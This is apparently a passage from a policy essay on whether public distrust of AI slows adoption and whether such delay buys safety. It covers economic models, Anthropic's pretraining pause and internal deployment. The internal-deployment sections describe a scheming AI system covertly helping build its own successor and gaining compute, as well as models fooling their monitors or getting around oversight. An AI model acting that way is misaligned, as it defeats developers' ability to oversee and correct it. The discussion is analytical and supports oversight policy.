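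Aversion did make the existing reluctance worse. When waits were long, people avoided the two-stage queue more if they knew a bot ran its first stage. Aversion grew slightly when real people answered the live chat, so experiments that rely on labels alone may underestimate it. But participants used the chatbot more when it performed better and when they saw the average waiting time for each option. Because companies can make both changes, this reluctance is unlikely to slow adoption for long.

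Frustration with bad design can also be mistaken for distrust. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked residents of New York and New Jersey to look for a live event they would like to attend, with a chance of winning tickets. Those who could search only by chatting with an AI took 26% longer than the others. They also placed a lower value on the event they chose than people who had ordinary filters. More advanced AI models didn't help. Without a menu, people searched too narrowly or asked for things that weren't on offer, and they got tired of writing requests. A customer who gave up on such a service might tell a pollster that they prefer to do without AI when they object only to the lack of a menu.

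The best evidence for aversion to AI in real transactions comes from a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which customers bought less when a sales chatbot disclosed that it was a bot. The same chatbot was used either way, so purchases fell because customers knew they were talking to a machine. Distrust did reduce sales, but only when the bot disclosed what it was.

### When somebody else makes the choice

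One company can decide for millions of customers whether they use AI, whereas the Bass model treats adoption as each person's own decision. Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, receives about 400,000 requests a day for help with orders through its chat service. According to *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), every customer starts with a chatbot and can go on to a human if it can't solve their problem, so even customers who would never have picked the chatbot use it.

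Workers often have a little more say in whether they use AI. In a field experiment at Taobao, Alibaba gave a randomly chosen group of its human service agents an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested replies. The agents could use the suggestions, edit them or ignore them, so Ni and colleagues estimated both the effect of having the assistant and the effect of using it. If agents used it in only half their chats, for example, the effect of using it would be about twice the average effect of having it. Workers' reluctance can therefore reduce the impact of a technology that their employer has already adopted.

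Agents with the assistant worked faster and got better ratings, but their customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. An expert who ignores such a tool may be protecting good work, which an observer could again mistake for aversion. Alibaba let the agents ignore the assistant, but another employer could set quotas for its use.

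Defaults can change behaviour without any order from an employer. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are better at hard questions. Yet almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. Habit or ignorance had probably held people back more than distrust, but a default changes the behaviour of wary users as easily as that of inattentive ones.

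People can also use AI without noticing. In another version of Allu and Kagan's experiment, an AI model worked behind what looked like an ordinary search box. Participants did about as well as those with conventional search, and didn't have to decide whether to talk to a machine. A patient who would refuse an AI diagnosis may never learn that AI software wrote up the doctor's notes.

Companies have a commercial reason not to disclose their use of AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews experiments in which people preferred AI-written answers when they didn't know the source, but liked them less after learning it. In 13 other experiments, by Schilke and Reimann, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust in the person or organisation that disclosed it. So distrust may lead companies to say less about their use of AI rather than use it less. A rule requiring disclosure would give customers back the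 chance to refuse AI.

Call-centre employment is a rough test of how much customers' dislike of AI protects human jobs. Few industries face more of that dislike, since 87% of customers in Gartner's survey called access to a human agent essential when companies use generative AI in customer service. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight are lower than a year earlier. The decline began in high-income countries, where people tend to be the most wary of AI. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs, but since ChatGPT's launch they have stalled or declined while other office jobs have kept growing.

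The timing fits AI as a cause but doesn't prove it, and the trend isn't universal. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the wider outsourcing industry in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding. Two researchers interviewed by Fortune (2026) offer explanations for such growth that don't depend on customers' distrust. The economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI makes it easier to trade labour across languages, while the sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky points to AI's remaining weaknesses.

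A fall of 5.3% in under three years is modest for work that chatbots can partly do. Some of the slow pace may come from customers who insist on a person, but chatbots that fail more than half the time would produce much the same result. Customers' dislike of chatbots has not stopped the decline.

Distrust measurably reduces the use of AI in sales and customer service when people know they are dealing with AI and have a human alternative. The effect is stronger after the AI has failed them or when a mistake would mean a long wait. None of these studies estimates how many months or years distrust delays the adoption of AI as a whole. Any effect on overall chatbot use, companies' decisions to adopt AI, or the use of AI tools built into other products is too small or too entangled with other causes to measure. Political distrust is harder to bypass, because companies cannot override a law or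 a local vote against a data centre by requiring employees to use AI or turning it on by default.

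## When a delay in adoption buys safety

Where distrust does hold back adoption, the time gained may or may not make anyone safer. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. AI does more harm the more widely people deploy it, so slow adoption limits the harm in the meantime.
2. Institutions and safety research can improve with time.
3. Somebody uses the time to improve them.
4. Nothing worse builds up while people wait.

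Suppose a school refuses for two years to let AI mark exams. The delay protects pupils from unfair marks by software and gives the school time to write an appeals procedure. But the school gains little if it then switches, in a single week, to far more powerful software that nobody has checked.

### Why waiting can pay

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In the model, each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology has disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries that switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming.

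Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20% chance of an eventual disaster. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so after 20 years without one the chance has fallen to about 8%. The best policy is to begin with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as the chance of disaster falls. They assume that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output, and that half the industries using the technology couldn't go back to the old one. Full adoption then takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology's output grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%.

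In the model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when people misuse it. When growth is fast, most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay forgoes only a small share of them.

Companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Wary customers could offset some of that haste, but they might slow the wrong industries. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax applied equally to every industry can't change the order in which industries adopt, even if the most dangerous go first. They give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be profitable for social media platforms and disastrous for democracy. Customers' distrust has a similar weakness, since people who refuse an AI doctor may still read AI-written posts.

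The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts, because they depend on numbers that nobody knows and on the assumption that people learn about the danger simply by waiting.

A delay can reveal a danger, and Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) point out in *Technology Speed Limits* that it also gives people time to reduce the danger by writing laws or doing safety research. They recommend that a regulator cap how much a technology can scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. Distrust is a much cruder limit. It may tighten after a well-publicised failure that reveals nothing serious, and loosen because a product has become more convenient.

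### What the time would be for

Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to spread slowly, propose one programme for building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Schools, hospitals and power grids would use AI to attack their own computer systems to find weak points before criminals do. More organisations would pay outside experts for reporting flaws. To guard against biological attacks, suppliers would screen orders for synthetic biology more thoroughly, and authorities would track who has access to dangerous materials. Trusted experts would use AI to try to make dangerous compounds and so find gaps in these defences. Governments would fund the work, build early warning systems and quickly share what they learned.

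They base much of their confidence on the history of the internet. Self-spreading programs once did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Defenders responded with automated testing, better browsers and faster repairs, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders have gained from those tools by using them too.

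Distrust can also reduce safety. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. If a hospital's managers are too wary of AI to let it test their network, their distrust gives the attacker a head start. Part of the resilience programme therefore requires faster adoption, at least by defenders.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have neglected resilience. Building it requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local bodies to act together, and the American government has spent decades adding procedures and opportunities to block decisions. Restricting AI companies is easier because a president can do it alone. It is also more satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action when they wrote, even in areas such as transparency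 and auditing, where people with opposed views of AI agreed.

They think attempts to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading delay the spread by a few months at most, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. If public distrust delayed adoption by a year, governments would have more time to prepare. But the agencies that failed to coordinate last year would face the same procedures this year, so extra time alone is not enough to support premise 3.

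### Learning that depends on use

One objection to waiting is that people discover many problems only by using a technology. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) models this objection in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed however little they use AI, but Gans assumes that people learn only through use. In his model, if AI is harmful and society adopts it at a fifth of the possible level, there is a one-in-five chance that the harm is discovered before the next decision.

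An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 unit in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that AI is harmful, in which case it also does 4 units of harm per period. Benefits and harms in the second period count for 90% as much as those in the first. On average, full adoption in the first period loses 0.2 units (1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2). But by the end of that period everyone knows whether AI is harmful and can drop it if it is. The 70% chance that it isn't makes the second period worth 0.63 units on average (0.9 × 0.7 × 1). The expected total is a gain of 0.43 units, so society should adopt AI at once despite the expected loss in the first period.

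If nobody can reverse the decision, full adoption loses 0.2 in the first period and another 0.18 in the second, and the best choice becomes not to adopt at all. If the chance of harm is 26% instead of 30%, the best choice is to adopt about half of what is possible, which reveals some of the danger without committing everyone to adoption. The case for delay is therefore strongest where adoption is hard to undo and people can learn about the danger without adopting.

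Gans thinks laboratory tests work for products that behave in the world as they did in the test, such as drugs and building materials, but work less well where AI changes how people behave. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial but still alter the habits of a whole population over several years.

Less use may also mean fewer early warnings. The essay *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes the outcry over the early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which it calls blatantly and aggressively misaligned. Some prominent sceptics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the podcast host Russ Roberts, grew more concerned about AI's dangers around that time. This is one observer's impression, but an alarming product probably worries more people if more people use it. By keeping people away from AI, distrust could reduce the number of incidents that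 would persuade governments to act.

Advocates of delay can reply that we can learn from an AI system's use without everyone using it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI system is fit for immediate release or needs a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator would release or withdraw the system depending on the results. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies. It finds that neither speed nor patience is better as a general rule, but that a small pilot can teach a company much of what it needs to know before it makes an irreversible commitment. The pilot has to build skills that will still be useful when the next model arrives.

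How much a society loses by learning from fewer users depends on how common the fault is. Suppose people use a system a million times a year, and distrust cuts that to half a million. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses will still turn up about 50 times. For a fault that occurs once in a million uses, the chance that it appears at all that year falls from 63% to 39%. Trials and wary customers can expose common faults but may miss rare ones, which can be the most serious.

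### When capability runs ahead of use

AI developers keep improving their models while the public hesitates to adopt them. This creates an overhang, a gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. If the gap later closes abruptly, institutions have to cope all at once with changes they could have absorbed gradually.

Suppose AI's capability doubles every year, and a society's exposure to harm is that capability multiplied by the percentage of organisations that use AI. In one case, use rises steadily from 20% to 80% over three years. In the other, distrust keeps use at 20% for two years, then fades, and use rises.

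| Year | Capability | Exposure if use rises steadily | Exposure if use stalls, then jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 240 | 80 |
| 3 | 8 | 640 | 640 |

The stall reduces exposure in years 1 and 2. But in the final year exposure grows eightfold, compared with less than threefold under steady adoption. Regulators and insurers would have spent the previous two years dealing with a much smaller problem. Kapoor and Narayanan have a similar worry about relying on restrictions alone, and compare their eventual failure to a dam breaking.

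An abrupt jump like that is most plausible in products people already have, because a software company can change a default for millions of people overnight, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. A hospital or a court still has to reorganise its work, which can take years even after everyone has stopped objecting.

An overhang also doesn't always make waiting a mistake. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has one, since the new technology improves whether or not anyone uses it, and a later disaster does more damage. Waiting is still better in the model because adoption speeds up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. The danger is that adoption speeds up for some other reason, such as a price cut or a competitor's success, before anyone has learned whether a disaster is likely.

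### How six weeks can shrink to three days

A delay at one point can achieve little if work continues elsewhere, as a recent decision by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shows. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

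In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The delay shrinks because pretraining is only one of the things that make AI more capable, and Anthropic didn't stop the others. Its researchers can still design better training methods and run smaller experiments, so the run that starts in January can use whatever they learned since November. A six-week pause in pretraining can therefore delay progress by much less than six weeks. Even a complete ban on training wouldn't stop all progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that companies could stockpile training data during a pause, and that engineers would keep making existing models more efficient.

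A shorter delay can achieve more if it holds up a step that can't be skipped. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help with research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this for as long as AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would push back the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

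In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the same group proposes a more drastic measure, which would limit companies to devoting 15% of their computing power to making AI more capable, starting in January 2027. The group estimates that this would cause a delay of about a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favour combining the two methods, because a cap slows research at once and a waiting period has more effect in the long run. All these figures come from one group's model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are, so the comparison between them is more informative than any single number.

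Delays in adoption can shrink in the same way. A bank that puts off buying an AI system for a year might use the year to tidy its data and train its staff, and then install the system in half the time. The bank's delay doesn't stop the developer's research and might even speed it up, since computing power that customers don't use is available for research. The AI Futures Project's proposal would slow research by making companies reserve at least 70% of their computing power for customers. However, companies with fewer customers also have less revenue to spend on research.

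The value of a delay depends on its timing as well as its length. *How to pace the US frontier* argues that time gained late is worth more, because the risks are higher by then and more capable AI can help with safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how to pace AI, gives another reason, which is that safety knowledge may lose value as models change. If half of it stays useful after each step up in capability, only a quarter is still useful after two steps. But waiting for better models before doing the safety work leaves people unprotected against the earlier ones. Public distrust slows adoption whenever people happen to feel it, which may be long before or long after a delay would be most useful.

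### Time that nobody uses

A delay without a plan may be wasted. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht thinks that halting AI progress and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder. He prefers to adjust the speed of development, but complains that nobody has worked out what this would mean in practice. In the earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also made slowing down conditional on using the time well.

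Anthropic at least controls both the delay and the work meant to fill it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects that include alignment. Outsiders can't easily check what the six-week pause achieves. In response to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a sham.

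When public distrust delays adoption, the people causing the delay can't use the time to make AI safer. A patient who insists on a human doctor can't test AI models or draft a law on liability. Even without a plan for using the time, journalists investigate failures, courts decide the first cases, and insurers learn what to charge. Distrust can also create political pressure for such a plan. But these are slow and indirect ways for a customer's refusal to lead to safety research.

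Safety work can also reduce risk without delaying new capabilities. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled an AI company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research, and customers. When the company moved computing power from customers to safety research early on, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51%, and new capabilities arrived on the same dates as before. With a starting risk of 25%, it fell to 14%. Both results were within one percentage point of the best policy tested that also cut capability research. The starting risks are assumptions, and the result depends on how productive safety research is. Distrust is relevant because when customers use less AI, they free computing power that the company could choose to give to safety research.

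### Weighing a year's delay

The premises and objections can be combined in a simple test. A delay is worth having if the following sum is positive:

net gain = size of the loss × cut in its probability × share of learning kept × share of risk that runs through public use − benefits forgone

If a possible catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and a year's delay in adoption would cut its probability by 0.5 percentage points, the delay would reduce expected harm by 5 units. If people forgo 3 units of benefit by using less AI during that year, the net gain is 2 units.

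Now suppose that 60% of the learning behind that safer outcome needs deployment, and that distrust cuts deployment in half. The other 40% of the learning is unaffected and half of the 60% still happens, so 70% remains. If the cut in probability shrinks in proportion, the gain is 3.5 units, which makes the delay only just worthwhile.

Finally, suppose that only a fifth of the risk comes from public use, and the rest comes from sources that customers' choices don't affect, such as a developer's laboratory. The gain falls to 0.7 units, well below the loss from delay.

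| Assumptions (added one at a time) | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| All learning continues, and all the risk runs through public use | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 60% of learning needs deployment, which halves | 3.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Only a fifth of the risk runs through public use | 0.7 | 3 | −2.3 |

All these numbers are invented, and changing them can change the result. In the second case, an overhang that raised the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.05 percentage points would turn the gain into a loss. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, even the third case would produce a net gain, of 7 units. People who expect a far worse catastrophe can therefore reasonably accept delays that others reject, provided they have some reason to think the delay lowers the risk.

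If the loss is 1,000 units and 70% of the learning is preserved, the delay breaks even only if about 86% of the risk comes from public use.

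## Where distrust bites and where catastrophic risk concentrates

The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on what share of catastrophic risk comes from public use of AI. Nobody has measured that share, but it helps to ask whose consent each use requires, because people who distrust a system can directly slow its adoption only if their consent is needed.

| Use of AI | Who decides | What a distrustful public can do directly |
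|---|---|---|
| Companionship | The user | Not use it |
| Art and writing | The artist or publisher, then the buyer | Not buy it, if they know AI made it |
| Medicine | The hospital, the doctor and often the patient | Ask for a human doctor |
| Driving | The operator, the authorities and the passenger | Not ride, though they still share the road |
| Hiring | The employer | Apply elsewhere |
| AI research inside an AI company | The company | Nothing |
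| Cyberattacks and other misuse | The attacker | Strengthen their own defences |
| Military use | The government and its contractors | Nothing until an election |

Refusal has the most effect on companion chatbots, which are useless without willing users. It has much less effect in hiring, where an applicant who objects to the employer's software may have to give up the job. Its effect is mixed in driving, because a nervous passenger can stay out of a self-driving car, but a pedestrian who doesn't want to share the street with one has to appeal to the city or state.

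AI can do serious harm in any of these everyday uses. A flawed hiring program, for example, could turn away thousands of qualified people. But that is far from mass death or a lasting loss of human control, and victims, journalists and courts may notice the problem while it is still limited. The main catastrophic risk from everyday uses is gradual disempowerment, which would happen through millions of ordinary decisions to replace people. Other accounts of catastrophic risk mostly concern the uses lower in the table, where the public has little or no direct say.

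### Inside the companies that build AI

Internal deployment means making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the world's most advanced systems will be deployed internally first and that some may never be released. There is precedent for this, since OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee also told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

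Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, train their public models to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters and usage limits. Their own researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also describes permissions that no customer gets. An internal system might read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. These permissions make the system more useful but also give it more ways to do damage if it malfunctions or an employee misuses it.

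The scenario that most worries Stix and colleagues begins with a scheming system, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The company doesn't notice and puts the system to work on AI research. The system then helps write the code and run the experiments for its own successor, faster than human engineers can review them. It could also gain computing power and influence over later models. Customers take no part in this, so they can't stop it by refusing to use the system. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies run their internal systems, and much of their account is informed speculation.

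Part of the problem is that the public learns little about systems used only inside a company. When a company releases a model, users report faults, researchers test it and journalists write about its failures, and the company often fixes what has become embarrassing. Kwon and Casper point out that a system kept inside the company produces none of these signals. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's account of its own risks in October 2026, and examples withheld from the public led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Seeing mistakes is a main trigger of aversion to AI, and the public doesn't see the ones an internal system makes.

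Companies also have less commercial reason to make internal systems safe. A developer that sells an unreliable product loses customers and reputation, and Stix and colleagues argue that the incentive to avoid these losses is weaker when the only users are its own staff. Public distrust may well make AI products safer, but it won't automatically do the same for the systems developers use themselves.

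### How much of the research AI already does

Internal deployment matters most if AI can do much of the work of building better AI. According to Kwon and Casper, Anthropic's chief executive estimated that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, but says AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

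Producing more code may not speed up research proportionally. If writing code takes up a third of a research project and AI makes that part ten times faster, the project still takes 70% as long as before, because choosing what to try and waiting for experiments are no faster.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some components, but humans remained involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's account of the findings. The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term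 covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, though it often means AI that builds its successor alone. Both statements can be true if AI helps with many steps but other steps still limit the overall speed. The interview also came later, and a company's chief has reasons to sound more upbeat in an interview than the company does in a safety report.

Experts disagree about where this trend leads. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, some observers think full automation is on the way, with a rapid acceleration that could impair people's ability to understand and control AI. Others see a mundane extension of existing software. If the second group is right, internal deployment is a smaller source of catastrophic risk than Stix and colleagues fear. Either way, the company decides whether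 to hand over more of the research to AI.

### Attackers and states

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan find the slow diffusion of AI reassuring, but they don't extend that reassurance to misuse, because attackers can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They say the outcome of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how resilient society is.

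Cybercrime in late 2026 fits this view. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. These attacks were not catastrophes, but public suspicion of AI did nothing to prevent them, because attackers depend little on anyone else's willingness to adopt AI.

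Developers can still withhold access. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first gave the model to a select group of trusted cyber defenders. Google says the model found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals around the world. Those hospitals were exposed whether or not their patients trusted AI, and Google decided who could use the model to look for the flaw first. The defenders' head start may be short, since Kapoor and Narayanan say freely available models are only months behind the best.

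Biological attacks depend on more people. AI may make some of the necessary knowledge easier to find, but Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker must also obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. A supplier who refuses a suspicious order can therefore stop an attack that the general public could not. But this requires the supplier to distrust the customer, which a supplier who is enthusiastic about AI can do equally well.

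The public influences military and other state uses of AI through elections and budgets, but secrecy weakens both channels. Employees sometimes have more immediate power. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors.

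### Less revenue, less research

People who refuse AI products might still slow the dangerous work indirectly. Developers need money, electricity and government permission, and an unhappy public can make all three harder to get.

Lost sales do not necessarily slow a developer's research, because customers use computing power as well as pay for it. Suppose a developer rents 100 units of computing power a year, uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research, and pays for a third of the total from sales and the rest from investment. If distrust cuts both use and sales by 20%, the developer can afford only about 93 units the next year. But customers now need only 48, which leaves 45 for research, more than before. If investors also cut their funding by 20%, the total falls to 80 units and research gets 32, a fifth less than at the start. With these invented numbers, distrust slows research only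 if it also leads investors to cut funding.

There is little sign of that so far. Fortune's figures from October 2026 imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. Tom's Hardware (2026) put their 2025 spending at about $410 billion. That would be an increase of up to about 80%, over a period in which Quinnipiac found Americans becoming more pessimistic about AI. Spending might have grown even faster if people had liked AI more. Not all of this money goes to AI, and only part of the AI spending pays for training frontier models.

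The boom could also end quickly. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their investments. The companies are betting on future revenue. If customers' reluctance persuaded investors that this revenue would never arrive, funding for research could fall much further than sales had. Weak products or high interest rates could have the same result, though, so it would be hard to tell how much distrust had contributed.

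Over time developers may need customers less. Stix and colleagues argue that income from selling access to models could quickly become much smaller than what a company might gain by using its best systems itself, particularly if they can do the work of scarce and expensive AI researchers. They also cite Safe Superintelligence, which was founded to build "one product: a safe superintelligence". A company with that plan doesn't intend to have customers in the meantime, so the risk of losing them can't restrain it.

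Distrust might even encourage companies to keep their best models secret. Stix and colleagues expect competition to give them reasons to do so, since releasing a model helps rivals catch up. If release also brings weak sales and public anger, a company gives up less by not releasing. This hasn't clearly happened, but it is a risk in relying on consumers to restrain frontier research.

### Local opposition to data centres

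A data centre is easier to stop than a research programme because it needs land, power and usually local approval. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion worth of projects blocked or delayed by early 2025, including $18 billion blocked outright. It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Residents can help block or delay these projects even if they have never used a chatbot.

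It is hard to say how much local opposition to data centers slows frontier AI. A delayed project may go ahead later, and a blocked one may move to a county that wants the tax revenue. Residents often object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, so a developer can sometimes win them over by paying for a new power line or using less water, without changing anything about its AI. A company that runs short of computing power can also limit its customers' use before its researchers'.

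Opposition adds less delay if something else would have held the project up anyway. Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 that the International Energy Agency sees delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment limiting the growth of data centres. If a site has to wait three years for a grid connection, a two-year planning dispute during that wait might not delay it further. Despite these limits, the agency expects data centres' electricity use to roughly double by 2030 under governments' stated policies.

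Local consent could affect safety more directly if it came with conditions about AI itself, not just about problems such as noise from cooling systems. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer developers access to energy and better security in exchange for transparency about the systems they deploy internally. Developers would then have a reason to accept scrutiny they could otherwise avoid.

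### What laws can reach

Laws are the most promising of the indirect routes because they can bind a company with no customers to lose. They also address what people fear, since most Americans in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Refusing to use AI does little to bring that about, and people who use it every day can vote for such laws as easily as people who avoid it.

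California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. It is hard to establish how much public distrust contributed to these laws, but they regulate how laboratories use models internally, which a consumer boycott could not do.

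Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in the American and European rules, one of which is uncertainty about what they cover. The two state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively internally" but don't define "extensively". A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand code, training data and a model's weights, but its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only to deployment outside the company.

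Internal systems also change too quickly for periodic checks. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, with new training and new tools. By March it may be able to do much more than it could in January. The company doesn't have to tell anyone until the next quarterly summary if each change counts as minor under its own criteria.

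The third weakness is that regulators know only what companies tell them. The two state laws require summaries but not the underlying test results, and neither provides an independent way to verify the summaries. The European Union's rules may also cover internal use, but they require detailed reports on a model only when a company places it on the market. The federal bill would let regulators ask for almost anything, but they would first have to know which company to ask. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must give regulators detailed trial plans and results before and during testing.

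Stricter rules would have drawbacks. When a company uses AI to speed up its research, it is both running a working system and developing a new one, so lawmakers can't easily regulate one activity without the other. Kwon and Casper warn that poorly scoped rules could burden legitimate research. That could include the safety research that the extra time is supposed to allow.

### Letting outsiders see

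Better information would give regulators and the public more to act on. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what developers should report about their models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. This includes how long models work without a human steering them, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested if a model can consistently fool its monitors. It also includes who has access and which uses the company forbids.

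Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models more broadly than Stix and colleagues do. They include any model that does sensitive work inside the developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. A rule limited to unreleased models would miss a public model that was helping to train its successor.

Outside inspection can find faults, but it depends on the company granting access. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who, with Anthropic's permission, spent three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Stix and colleagues want companies to test internal systems for scheming before using them, set up a board to oversee internal deployment, and share the results with selected government agencies.

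Disclosure could also backfire. A company that reveals how it uses AI in research may help its competitors, and details of its safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. If one developer reported that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, others might feel they had to follow. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted auditors.

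They also mention that a company that admits giving its models a lot of autonomy could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. This is a risk of disclosure for the company, but it is also how public distrust could start to affect internal deployment. Giving the public only general summaries would limit that effect, because the details most likely to alarm people would go only to regulators and auditors.

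## What is lost when people refuse better machine judgment

People's refusal to use AI most affects its everyday uses, and in some of those the machine does the job better than the person it would replace. Refusing the machine in those cases does harm, and in driving and medicine researchers can measure part of it by counting injuries and undetected cancers.

### How safe driverless cars are

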